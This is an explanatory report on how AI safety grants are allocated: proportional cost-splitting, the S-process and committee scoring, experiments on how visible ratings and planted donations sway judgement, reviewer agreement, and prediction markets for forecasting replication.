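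When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total. If they are giving away $3 million and $1 million and both want to fund a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. If the larger funder thinks the project should get only $100,000 and the smaller one thinks it should get $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in the same 3-to-1 ratio and the smaller funder pays the rest, so each pays $75,000.

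This is a response to funder chicken, which the Lightcone Commons page *The commons without the tragedy* also describes. A fixed rule saves funders from haggling, but the smaller funder in the first example could still save $100,000 by pretending not to want the project. The rule therefore works best among funders who are honest about what they value.

Funders can read records of the evaluators' debates and follow an evaluator's priorities from one round to the next. Over time, they should be able to see who changed their mind for good reasons and whose preferred projects did well. Until results come in, the 2% fee rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust. An evaluator who attracts $2 million earns $40,000 whether or not the projects succeed, but earns nothing by persuading a funder to save the money for a better opportunity. SFF's process has included an option to hold money back for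 later rounds.

*Lightcone Commons* also drops some of SFF's rules. Projects don't need a speculation grant, and evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. Mowshowitz plans to evaluate only subjects he knows, which should give him more time for each project. However, an application outside every evaluator's expertise could go unread. By default, evaluators can see each other's rankings, and each application comes with star ratings from Lightcone's staff. These ratings could save a lot of time, but they could also lead evaluators to make the same mistakes.

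The first round closed to new applicants on 23 August 2026. Habryka expected it to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due around 23 October. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and the other provisional commitments came to about $14 million, including $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants. The round may have grown well beyond the plan, because Manifund estimates $45 million for the platform in 2026 and the second round isn't due to finish until January 2027.

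### Committee scoring at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund has used a more conventional method, in which its managers rate applications numerically and compare the ratings with a minimum called the funding bar. Averaging a committee's ratings can reverse the result of the S-process. Suppose that Maria and Ken's scores for the first dollar were ratings out of ten and the bar was 5.5. The course, with an average of 6, would get a grant. The research project and the newsletter would get nothing, even though each had full marks from one of them.

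One advantage of a bar is that a low rating counts against a project, so one enthusiast can't easily outweigh everyone else's worries. Another is that the fund can raise the bar when money is short. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, 2023) reported that the fund did so at the end of 2022, and that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. That figure assumes that the managers rated projects consistently throughout the year, which is hard to guarantee. The fund later put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above the bar because it was unsure how much money it would have.

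The committee was also much faster than an S-process round. Its median response time was 29 days, even though applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Funds that join Lightcone Commons can keep their own way of making decisions, so the Long-Term Future Fund could rank projects by committee and still split the cost with funders who follow a single evaluator.

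## Experiments on how visible ratings change judgement

When several regrantors or recommenders back the same project, the records rarely show whether they copied each other or each independently saw that it was good. Experimenters can separate these explanations by choosing at random what people see. Most of the experiments involved songs, forum comments or petitions, but in two, scientists reviewed real grant applications.

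### Songs in parallel worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

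In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than popular songs did among independent listeners, who couldn't see the counts. Which songs did best also varied more between worlds than between separate groups of independent listeners. Quality still had some effect. The songs that independent listeners liked most rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

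Both effects were larger in a second experiment, in which the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them at random. The ordering probably changed which songs people noticed as well as what they thought of them, since the median visitor listened to only one song. Some of the difference may be due to the participants, who were 74% female in the second experiment, up from 36%. Funding platforms also have to put something at the top of the page, and Abramovitch found Trazzi's proposal partly because it was high on the site.

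The question of which song is best has no correct answer, so Salganik and colleagues measured quality by popularity among independent listeners. Their experiment therefore shows that visible counts make outcomes more arbitrary, but not that they make people wrong about a fact.

### Planted votes

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested whether a single vote could have a similar effect. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, they studied 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. The planted upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. The site didn't sort comments by score, so a better position on the page can't explain the effect.

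The planted downvotes had no overall effect, because some readers added their own downvotes and others corrected them with upvotes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team also checked whether the planted votes had merely attracted people who upvote a lot. They found little sign of this and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

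Glenski and Weninger ran a similar test on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 Reddit comments, and got partly opposite results (*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, 2016).

| Average change in final score | News site comments | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a planted upvote | +25% | +11% | no clear effect |
| After a planted downvote | no overall effect | −5% | −37% |

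One likely reason is that Reddit sorts by score. A downvoted comment moves down the page, so fewer people see it and can correct the vote. The exact percentages deserve little weight because a few very popular items strongly affect Reddit's averages. But together, the two experiments suggest that how a site displays a project may affect whether early criticism reduces support for it or prompts others to defend it.

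People may not notice that other people's votes affect them. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted. If Manifund asked regrantors to name the people whose opinions had influenced a grant, the answers would probably be incomplete.

Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* describes a small experiment on LessWrong, which many AI safety researchers and funders read. A coin toss decided whether the first comment on a new post began "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a generic reason such as "not enough math". A month later, the eight posts with a positive first comment had an average score of 44, and the nine with a negative one had 21. One very popular post accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the average for posts with a positive first comment falls to 33. A difference this large could easily be due to chance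 in a sample of 17 (*p* = 0.11), so the result is only suggestive.

### Planted gifts

The experiment closest to an open grant platform took place on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues picked 200 new, unfunded projects and donated to 100 of them at random. Of the projects they donated to, 70% later attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The first group received 2.49 later donations on average and the second received 1.11 (results quoted in Healy 2014, *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*).

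They then varied the number of planted donors. Each one gave 1% of the project's goal, which was at most $5,000.

| Planted donors | Projects that attracted another donor |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One | 74% |
| Four | 87% |

The difference between one donor and four was small enough to be chance. Planted gifts were never more than $50 and barely brought a project closer to its goal, so other donors were probably responding to the fact that somebody had given. This suggests that Chen's small signalling donations on Manifund could have a real effect when they come first, but much less when three other regrantors have already given. Attracting one more donor is a modest result, though, since a project with two or three small gifts can still fall far short of its goal.

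The same team found lasting effects on two other sites. On Epinions, a review site, a planted "very helpful" rating raised the number of later positive ratings from 11.4 to 14.9 over two weeks. Highly productive Wikipedia editors who received a planted award later received more awards from other editors.

With petitions, however, the team found no statistically significant effect. They added 12 signatures to each of 100 petitions on Change.org, and these gained 2.32 more on average, against 1.74 for 100 petitions they left alone. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports another test, using 400 petitions about economic inequality that the researchers created themselves. Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. One person signed 321 of the 400. After excluding people who signed more than one, the researchers found that the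 average petition gained 0.47 signatures if it started with five and 0.81 if it started with 59. This effect was real but tiny, at about one extra signature for every 150 planted.

Every petition in the second experiment had at least five signatures, so it couldn't test the change from no supporters to one, which accounted for most of the effect on Kickstarter. Signing is also free, and other people may learn little from a signature about whether the signer thought about the matter.

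### When seeing other people's estimates helps

Unlike most votes and gifts, numerical estimates can be checked against a correct answer. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions about Switzerland and could revise their answers several times. Some students saw no one else's answers, some saw the average of their group's answers, and others saw all of them. When students saw other people's answers, their own became more similar and they became more confident, but their groups did not become more accurate.

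Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, also found that people's estimates grew more alike. However, the group average became more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts, and tended to become less accurate when one central person influenced everybody else.

The result depends on who keeps their original estimate. Suppose four people estimate how many students a training course will attract. They guess 100, 120, 160 and 180, and the true number is 100.

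| What happens | New average |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone else's estimate | 140 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 140 |
| The same, but the person who said 100 doesn't move | 135 |
| The same, but the person who said 180 doesn't move | 145 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 180 | 160 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 100 | 120 |

If everyone moves halfway to the average, the estimates become more alike but the average doesn't change. Lorenz and colleagues saw a similar result. The average improves if the most accurate people revise least, and Becker and colleagues found that they did. People who know a subject well may have good reason to trust their own answer.

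This doesn't fully explain why the two studies differ, because the students in Zurich also had equal influence on each other. Lorenz and colleagues had only a dozen groups, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. In both studies, though, convergence was not a sign of accuracy. In every row of the table except the first, the four people end up closer together, but the average improves in only two.

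### When grant reviewers see each other's scores

Scientists who review grants might be harder to sway than students or Reddit users. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues asked 277 medical school faculty to review 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Each reviewer scored a proposal from 1 to 8, then saw a range of scores presented as coming from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range and always placed it above or below the reviewer's own score. Everyone was anonymous, and the prizes of $500 or $1,000 depended only on the original scores.

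Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, nearly always by one point and towards the invented range. Nobody in a control group that saw no other scores changed theirs. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated that only about a third of the winners would have kept their prizes if the revised scores had counted. Real scores would displace fewer winners because they would partly reflect the quality of the proposal.

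Changing a score isn't necessarily a mistake, because a reviewer who learns that several other experts disagree should usually adjust a little, and these reviewers had no way of knowing that the experts didn't exist. Teplitskiy made this point in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*. He was concerned instead that some groups changed their scores more than others.

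The most-cited tenth of the reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the others. Women changed theirs about 13 points more often than men, though this gap disappeared in subfields where about 60% of the reviewers were women. The most-cited reviewers' original scores were no closer to those of their fellow reviewers, and men's and women's were about equally close. Reviewers who changed their scores less often therefore gained influence without any sign that they judged better. Closeness to other reviewers' scores is a weak test of judgement, since a reviewer who disagrees with everyone may be right. But these results give no reason to expect the improvement that Becker and colleagues found, which depends on the most accurate people changing their answers least.

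### Do low scores weigh more?

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one, in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals on microbes in the human body. Five proposals won up to $50,000 each. Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points compared with reviewers who saw similar scores, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

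However, reviewers who gave the top score could only be shown lower scores, and those who gave the bottom score could only be shown higher ones. The fairest comparison therefore uses middling scores, because those reviewers could be shown either. Middling scores fell by 0.63 points when reviewers saw lower scores and rose by 0.56 when they saw higher ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap widens to 0.66 against 0.50 after adjusting for the original score and the reviewer's characteristics, and to 0.91 against 0.51 when comparing reviews by the same person. Lower scores probably do influence reviewers more than higher ones, but it's unclear how much more for middling proposals.

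The difference is much clearer at the extremes. In the first experiment, reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. Suppose a risky project gets an 8 and a 2, and a safe one gets two 5s, so both average 5. If the reviewers then see each other's scores, the 8 may well drop to a 7 while the 2 stays the same, and the safe project wins. For funders seeking big successes, this is a bigger concern than a small bias in the middle of the scale.

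In the second experiment, the reviewers also had to explain their decisions. Those who saw lower scores were the most likely to discuss the proposal itself, and they mostly wrote about its weaknesses. One of them cut a 5 to a 3 and pointed out that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a major factor affecting the results. This flaw may have been real even though the low scores were invented. Disagreement can therefore usefully lead people to look again, though the reviewers might have found as many neglected strengths if someone had told them to look for those.

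Discussion may not solve the problem either. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments on how scientists evaluate each other's work. In one, from 2012, two matched panels in Finland judged the same 65 grant proposals. Two members of each panel scored each proposal separately, and the panel then discussed it and agreed on a score. The panels' agreed scores differed by at least two points out of six for 26% of the proposals. If each panel had averaged its two original scores instead, this would have happened for 14%.

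Averaging may explain part of that improvement, because averages tend to cluster in the middle. The two methods tied on a standard measure of agreement, so the time-consuming discussions did not make the panels more consistent. The panels' agreed scores were also lower than the averages, so discussion may have made the panels more cautious. Nobody knows which scores were more accurate, and the whole field has this problem. Boudreau concludes that the experiments show changes in reviewers' behaviour more clearly than any improvement in their judgement.

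### Copying and learning on lending and crowdfunding sites

Lending sites offer a partial way around this problem because borrowers eventually repay or default. Zhang and Liu (2012), in *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets*, studied Prosper, a US site where many people each lend part of a loan. They followed the same loan requests over time, so that fixed differences in quality between borrowers would not bias the result, and found that requests that had already raised more money attracted more.

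Zhang and Liu then looked for a pattern that only learning would produce. If 20 people lend to someone with an excellent credit grade, they may know nothing beyond the grade, but 20 people who lend to someone with a poor grade may know something it doesn't show. A lender who learns from others should therefore be more influenced by the second group, while one who copies blindly should treat the two groups alike. In their data, earlier lenders did have more influence when the borrower's credit grade was poor, and less when the borrower had endorsements from friends. The learning explanation also predicted loan performance better than blind copying did.

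This is good evidence that people can follow a crowd intelligently, though the early loans were not randomly assigned. By the same reasoning, three grants to an unknown applicant with an odd proposal may be more informative than three to a famous organisation.

Donors also seem to consider who gave earlier. Using crowdfunding data and five experiments, *The Small Predicts Large Effect in Crowdfunding* reports that people are more likely to support a new project if the early gifts are mostly small. People tend to assume that large early gifts came from the founder's friends or relatives, so they treat these gifts as weaker evidence of what others really think.

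The effect of other people's gifts can also change during a campaign. Crosetto and Regner (2018) found signs of information cascades in the first 10% of the funding period on the German site Startnext. Yet 55% of the projects that succeeded were not on track to do so three-quarters of the way through the period. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* reports that seeing other people's gifts can even put donors off near the end, based on data from the fundraising site JGive and two experiments with undergraduates.

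### What applies to a platform of named experts

Expertise probably protects only partly against copying, since medical faculty changed nearly half of their scores after seeing invented numbers. The first supporter may also matter on Manifund, which has so few regrantors that a project may only ever get two or three opinions, making the first a large share of the total. But regrantors often talk to applicants before giving, so they have less reason to rely on other donors than a Kickstarter donor who knows nothing else about a project.

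Showing names could make people more or less likely to follow others' judgements. The grant reviewers were anonymous, so they had little reason to worry about their reputations, but regrantors are named. Regrantors also know each other, and van de Rijt and colleagues thought that signatures from friends or acquaintances would very likely influence people more than signatures from strangers. But names also help people choose whose judgement to follow. A reader who knew that Hubinger had mentored Hoogland could give Hubinger's grant to Timaeus more weight than a stranger's, or less if they were worried about favouritism.

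The largest gap in the evidence concerns written reasons. The music listeners saw download counts, and the grant reviewers saw a range of scores. Only Gwern's experiment used comments, and he deliberately kept the reasons generic. None of these experiments tested anything like Gleave's comment on Timaeus, in which he told readers how far to trust his opinion. Detailed reasons could let people check a claim instead of deferring to a number, but they could also give the most persuasive writer too much influence.

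The tendency of low scores to persist matters most when a committee averages its ratings, as in the worked example from the Long-Term Future Fund's method. It should matter less in the S-process, where one recommender's zero doesn't cancel another's enthusiasm, and least in regranting, where refusals are mostly invisible.

These effect sizes are unlikely to carry over, but a platform could measure its own by making small donations to randomly chosen new proposals. If a donation raised the share of proposals that attract other donors from 39% to 70%, as on Kickstarter, a test with about 80 proposals would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Manifund funded 144 projects in 2025, so this is feasible. Detecting a rise of only ten percentage points would take about 770 proposals, more than the 520 projects Manifund has ever funded.

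## Crowds and experts compared on the same projects

Even if people copy each other, a crowd might choose better projects than specialists would. Testing this requires both groups to judge the same proposals, and someone to check later how the projects turned out. Such comparisons are rare, and the best-known one is about theatre projects.

In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda asked a panel of national experts to assess theatre projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and compared their choices with the crowd's. The two groups agreed significantly more often than chance would predict, even though Mollick and Nanda had chosen theatre because crowds and experts could easily have very different tastes there. When the groups disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project the experts would have turned down. Those projects turned out no worse than the ones both groups liked. Mollick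 and Nanda concluded that crowdfunding can complement expert judgement by giving good projects a second chance, particularly when the people in the crowd are also the eventual users.

Agreement alone doesn't show that either group is right. Suppose half of 1,000 proposals are good, and the crowd and the experts each judge 70% of them correctly, with independent errors.

| Who would fund the project | Number of projects | Share that are good |
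|---|---|---|
| Both | 290 | 84% |
| Only the crowd | 210 | 50% |
| Only the experts | 210 | 50% |
| Neither | 290 | 16% |

The two groups agreed on 58% of the projects, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Mollick and Nanda found that projects both groups liked did not do much better than those only the crowd liked. The experts' opinions seem to have added little to the crowd's choice, at least for the outcomes that Mollick and Nanda could measure. Perhaps both groups were responding to the same things, such as a well-made pitch.

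### Why a fair comparison is difficult

The theatre study can't show whether the crowd chose better than the experts would have. Kickstarter pays out only if a campaign reaches its goal, so most projects in the bottom two rows of the table have no results to examine. Mollick and Nanda could check whether the crowd had backed bad plays, but not whether it had missed good ones that the experts would have funded.

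A platform could solve this problem by paying for some projects that only one group liked. Suppose 50% of the projects that only the experts liked would succeed, and 30% of those that only the crowd liked. A trial would need about 90 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $5,000 each, the smallest grant in grantmaking.ai's first round, the trial would cost about $900,000, or most of that round's budget.

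Crowds also select themselves. The experts assessed the projects they were given, but Kickstarter's backers had found the projects on their own, and some probably knew the people involved. An applicant with a large following can bring in supporters, as Act I did from Twitter. The amount a project raises therefore depends partly on how many people the applicant can reach, which is much less useful for judging a mathematician than for judging a theatre company.

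The measure of success can also favour the crowd. If success means ticket sales, a play with 500 backers starts with up to 500 likely customers, so its popularity helps it both to raise money and to score well afterwards. Experts can benefit in the same way. Scientists who review grants belong to the community whose citations later count as success, so a fashionable topic may get both high scores and many citations. A fair test needs a measure of success that neither group can influence, or at least judges who don't know who chose each project.

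### How much experts agree with each other

Comparing a crowd with experts is a demanding test only if the experts judge well themselves. One way to check this is to measure how much they agree, using inter-rater reliability, which is roughly the correlation between different reviewers' scores for the same proposals. It is 1 if their scores match perfectly and 0 if one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

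In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Forty-three reviewers scored 25 real applications, and their inter-rater reliability was zero. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

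Discussion increased agreement only within each panel. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. An applicant could therefore have predicted almost nothing about the next panel's opinion from the first panel's, even when the first panel was united.

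However, the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, some after a revision, so the reviewers were trying to rank proposals that had beaten most of the competition. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) examined scores for the full range of applications, including 2,076 submitted to the NIH and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Reliability was above 0.6 in both groups, but when they kept only the best proposals, estimates of zero became quite plausible. They also showed that an estimate can be zero by chance when each proposal has only a few reviewers. For Pier and colleagues' data, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.14, so reviewers' agreement on the top proposals was low but not necessarily absent.

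A single review is a weak guide even when the proposals vary widely. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). The reliability of one review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need eight to about 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

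These figures come from a standard formula. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *n* independent reviews has reliability:

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The table applies it to reviewers like the Norwegian ones and to weaker judges.

| Number of reviews | Each has reliability 0.25 | Each has reliability 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

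The average score of 30 weak judges is slightly more consistent than that of nine good ones, so a crowd can look reliable just because it is large. But if all 30 like a proposal because it is funny, another 30 probably will too, and the average will be very reliable without helping to predict whether the research will work. The formula also assumes that the judges score independently, which people on a public page often don't.

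Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers whom funders had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although the researchers had predicted that they would disagree less. These specialists may have noticed problems about which well-informed people can reasonably differ, or funders may have sent them the most complicated applications. Reviewers who were consistently harsh or generous accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so removing them would change little. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application.

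Not every funder has this problem. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union research programme, even before they discussed each proposal. Some disagreement is also useful, because reviewers who always agree may all be missing the same thing.

### Whether expert scores predict results

Reviewers could also agree on the wrong proposals, so their scores need to be checked against results. In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with what the grants later produced. Better scores went with better results, even among applicants with similar track records who had applied in the same field and year. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations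 and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The second figure suggests that reviewers can recognise some potential hits in advance, which is encouraging for hits-based giving.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. A random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Only grants in the top 2% clearly stood out from those below them.

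Despite the 1% figure, the rankings could make a real difference to a funder that makes hundreds of grants, though they are useless for predicting how one grant will turn out. In the same data, each percentage point of ranking corresponded to about 9.6 citations on average, so grants ranked at 5% received roughly 96 more citations than those ranked at 15%. The typical grant received about 128.

Some of this advantage may not reflect good judgement. Fang and colleagues point out that papers attracted more citations over the years while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But comparing raw citation counts across fields adds noise that could hide real skill. After Li and Agha adjusted for field and year, better scores still predicted more citations.

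*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests another possible explanation, that the top 2% stand out because well-known scientists attract both high scores and citations. Fame probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' earlier publications, though a publication record doesn't fully capture a scientist's reputation.

### Why the best proposals are the hardest to rank

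These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a test looks weaker when it is applied only to people or projects that have already done well on it. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give an example from pilot training. Across all applicants, scores on a screening test correlated at 0.64 with completing the course. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, because these applicants differed much less from each other, not because the test had become worse.

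This can also make reviewers seem to agree less than they do, as it did at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders. Its reviewers' scores differed from each application's mean by only about half a point on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was the smallest disagreement of the four funders, but the reliability of a single review was also the lowest, at 0.18. Dam's applications all received similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their order.

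The NIH studies have the same problem. In Lindner and Nakamura's data, 97% of the new projects that the NIH funded had scores in the best 30%. About 15% of the grants went to applications that NIH staff had picked ahead of others with better scores, and staff often negotiated changes to projects before funding them. A funded project with a poor score is therefore probably better than its score, which makes the scores look less useful than they are. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, so they had a reason to defend them, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

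Even after correcting for restriction of range, reviewers' scores are only weakly correlated with citations. The correlation in Fang and colleagues' sample was about 0.09. If scores and results followed a bell curve, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.19 across all applications. This is only a rough estimate because a few papers get a very large share of all citations.

Reviewers seem to be better at identifying weak proposals than at choosing between strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of this gap arises because the fundable scores covered a much narrower range of the scale than the unfundable ones, so a small difference of opinion could change the verdict on a strong application. Even so, expert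 scores help least when a funder can afford only half of the good proposals and has to choose among them.

### What carries over to AI safety

There is very little evidence comparing crowds and experts on AI safety projects, and it is hard to interpret. Lightcone did well with both the voters in EA Community Choice and Manifund's regrantors. MATS did poorly in the same vote, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators had backed it heavily a year earlier. But if the voters thought MATS already had enough money, the two groups were judging different things.

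The theatre result probably applies best to projects whose users are in the crowd. People who go to plays know what they enjoy, so a play's backers are well qualified to judge it. Similarly, former students can judge a training course, researchers can judge a software tool they use every day, and a crowd could judge whether Trazzi's clips were worth watching. A crowd would have much more trouble judging whether a new method can reveal what a neural network is doing, and the public, who would benefit if the method worked, may never hear of it.

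Experts may not judge AI safety research well. NIH reviewers work in established fields where people broadly agree on what a sound experiment looks like. AI safety is younger, and its researchers still disagree about which problems matter, so their scores may well be less reliable than those of NIH reviewers.

The small number of judges makes this worse. If AI safety reviewers are about as consistent as the Norwegian ones, the average of grantmaking.ai's three reviewers has a reliability of about 0.5, and a lone regrantor's opinion about 0.25. Luck would then decide many applications. This matters less when applicants can approach several funders with different tastes, since one mistaken refusal doesn't end the project, but more if those funders all ask the same few people for advice.

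The possibility of harm is the best reason not to apply the theatre result too widely. Mollick and Nanda's crowd was more willing than the experts to fund a project. In theatre, this does little damage and sometimes gets a good play funded, but it is dangerous when a project could do serious harm.

Specialists could therefore be most useful for catching serious problems, leaving regrantors or a wider group to choose among the projects that pass. This would rely on reviewers' judgments where they agree most, rather than on small differences between their scores for good proposals. But the evidence is indirect, because none of these studies measured harm. A reviewer who easily spots a badly designed experiment may still miss a dangerous one.

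## Prediction markets and forecasts of project success

A reviewer's score of 7 out of 8 is hard to check because it isn't a prediction of any particular result. If the reviewer instead forecasts a 70% chance that the project will train 50 students by June, anyone can check in June whether it did, and a few dozen such forecasts begin to show how good the forecaster is. Funders can collect forecasts by asking people for them or by letting people bet on the results.

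### How a price becomes a probability

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) gave researchers $100 each to bet on whether 44 published psychology results would replicate, meaning that a new team repeating the study would find the same effect. For each study, the researchers traded contracts that paid $1 if the result replicated and nothing otherwise.

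Suppose the contract costs 40 cents and a trader thinks the result has a 60% chance of replicating. The contract is worth 60 cents to her on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is only 30% bets the other way, which pushes the price down. When nobody wants to trade any more, the price is the group's forecast, so 55 cents means a 55% chance of replicating.

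A prediction market's price isn't quite the same as the traders' average opinion. Suppose 70 traders think the chance is 99%, 30 think it is 60%, and they all stake the same sum. The price settles at 70 cents because 70% of the money is on one side, but the average opinion is 87%. Dreber and colleagues still thought it reasonable to read prices as probabilities, especially when everyone starts with the same amount and bets are small.

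Prediction markets should be less prone to cascades than donation pages, because a trader with new information makes money by acting on it, and makes more the further the price is from the truth.

### Betting on replications

The final prices in Dreber's markets were on the right side of 50% for 29 (71%) of the 41 replications finished in time. Before trading, the traders had estimated each study's chance of replicating in a survey, and their average estimate was right 58% of the time. Giving more weight to people who called themselves experts on a topic reduced this to 50%.

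*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these results with those of three similar projects, including a 2018 project by Camerer and colleagues on experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. The last row of the table shows a later test from *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026).

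| Studies | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber, one study omitted) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, repeated in many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four projects | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |
| Social psychology and decision-making (Chandrashekar) | 28 | 57% | 64% | 64% |

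Researchers can predict to some extent which results will replicate, but their accuracy varies. In economics, their forecasts did no better than a forecast that every study would replicate.

The markets' lead over the surveys is small. The gap between 73% and 66% could be due to chance, although prices were significantly closer to the outcomes, missing by 38 percentage points on average against 42 for the surveys. Most of this advantage seems to come from prices being closer to 0% or 100% than the survey averages were. When Gordon and colleagues replaced each survey average with the share of people who thought the study would probably replicate, the surveys' error fell to 39 points. Markets and surveys also tend to agree. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* found a correlation of 0.94 between the two methods' forecasts of replication rates in different fields.

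A grant platform could therefore get most of the benefit of a prediction market by asking people who have read a proposal to write down a probability privately. However, the surveys always came before the markets. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that this may have improved the survey answers, perhaps because people who were about to bet took more care.

A simple rule based on *p*-values did about as well as the markets. The *p*-value of a result measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect, so a low one is stronger evidence. In the pooled data, about 74% of findings with a *p*-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organisers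 set the markets' opening prices from *p*-values. The opening prices were right 76% of the time, and the final prices 69%. The margins of error overlap, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

Grant proposals have no *p*-value, but something equally easy to check, such as whether the applicant finished their last project on time, may help predict a project's success. A platform should look for such a predictor before it builds a market.

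Traders were also too optimistic. Across the four pooled projects, the average price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Predictions of failure were right about nine times out of ten, compared with about two-thirds of the time for predictions of success. Some of the failed replications may have been wrong, since their samples were sometimes too small. Still, the pattern resembles grant review, where experts agree more about weak proposals than about strong ones.

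The largest project of this kind, SCORE, involved 865 researchers and was funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of the 274 claims it tested (55%) replicated. The Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) describes human experts as "reasonably accurate" at forecasting which claims would replicate, as the earlier results also suggest.

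### Calibration and the Brier score

Counting right and wrong answers treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. Calibration is one better way to judge forecasters. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for instance by giving every project a 50% chance when half of them succeed.

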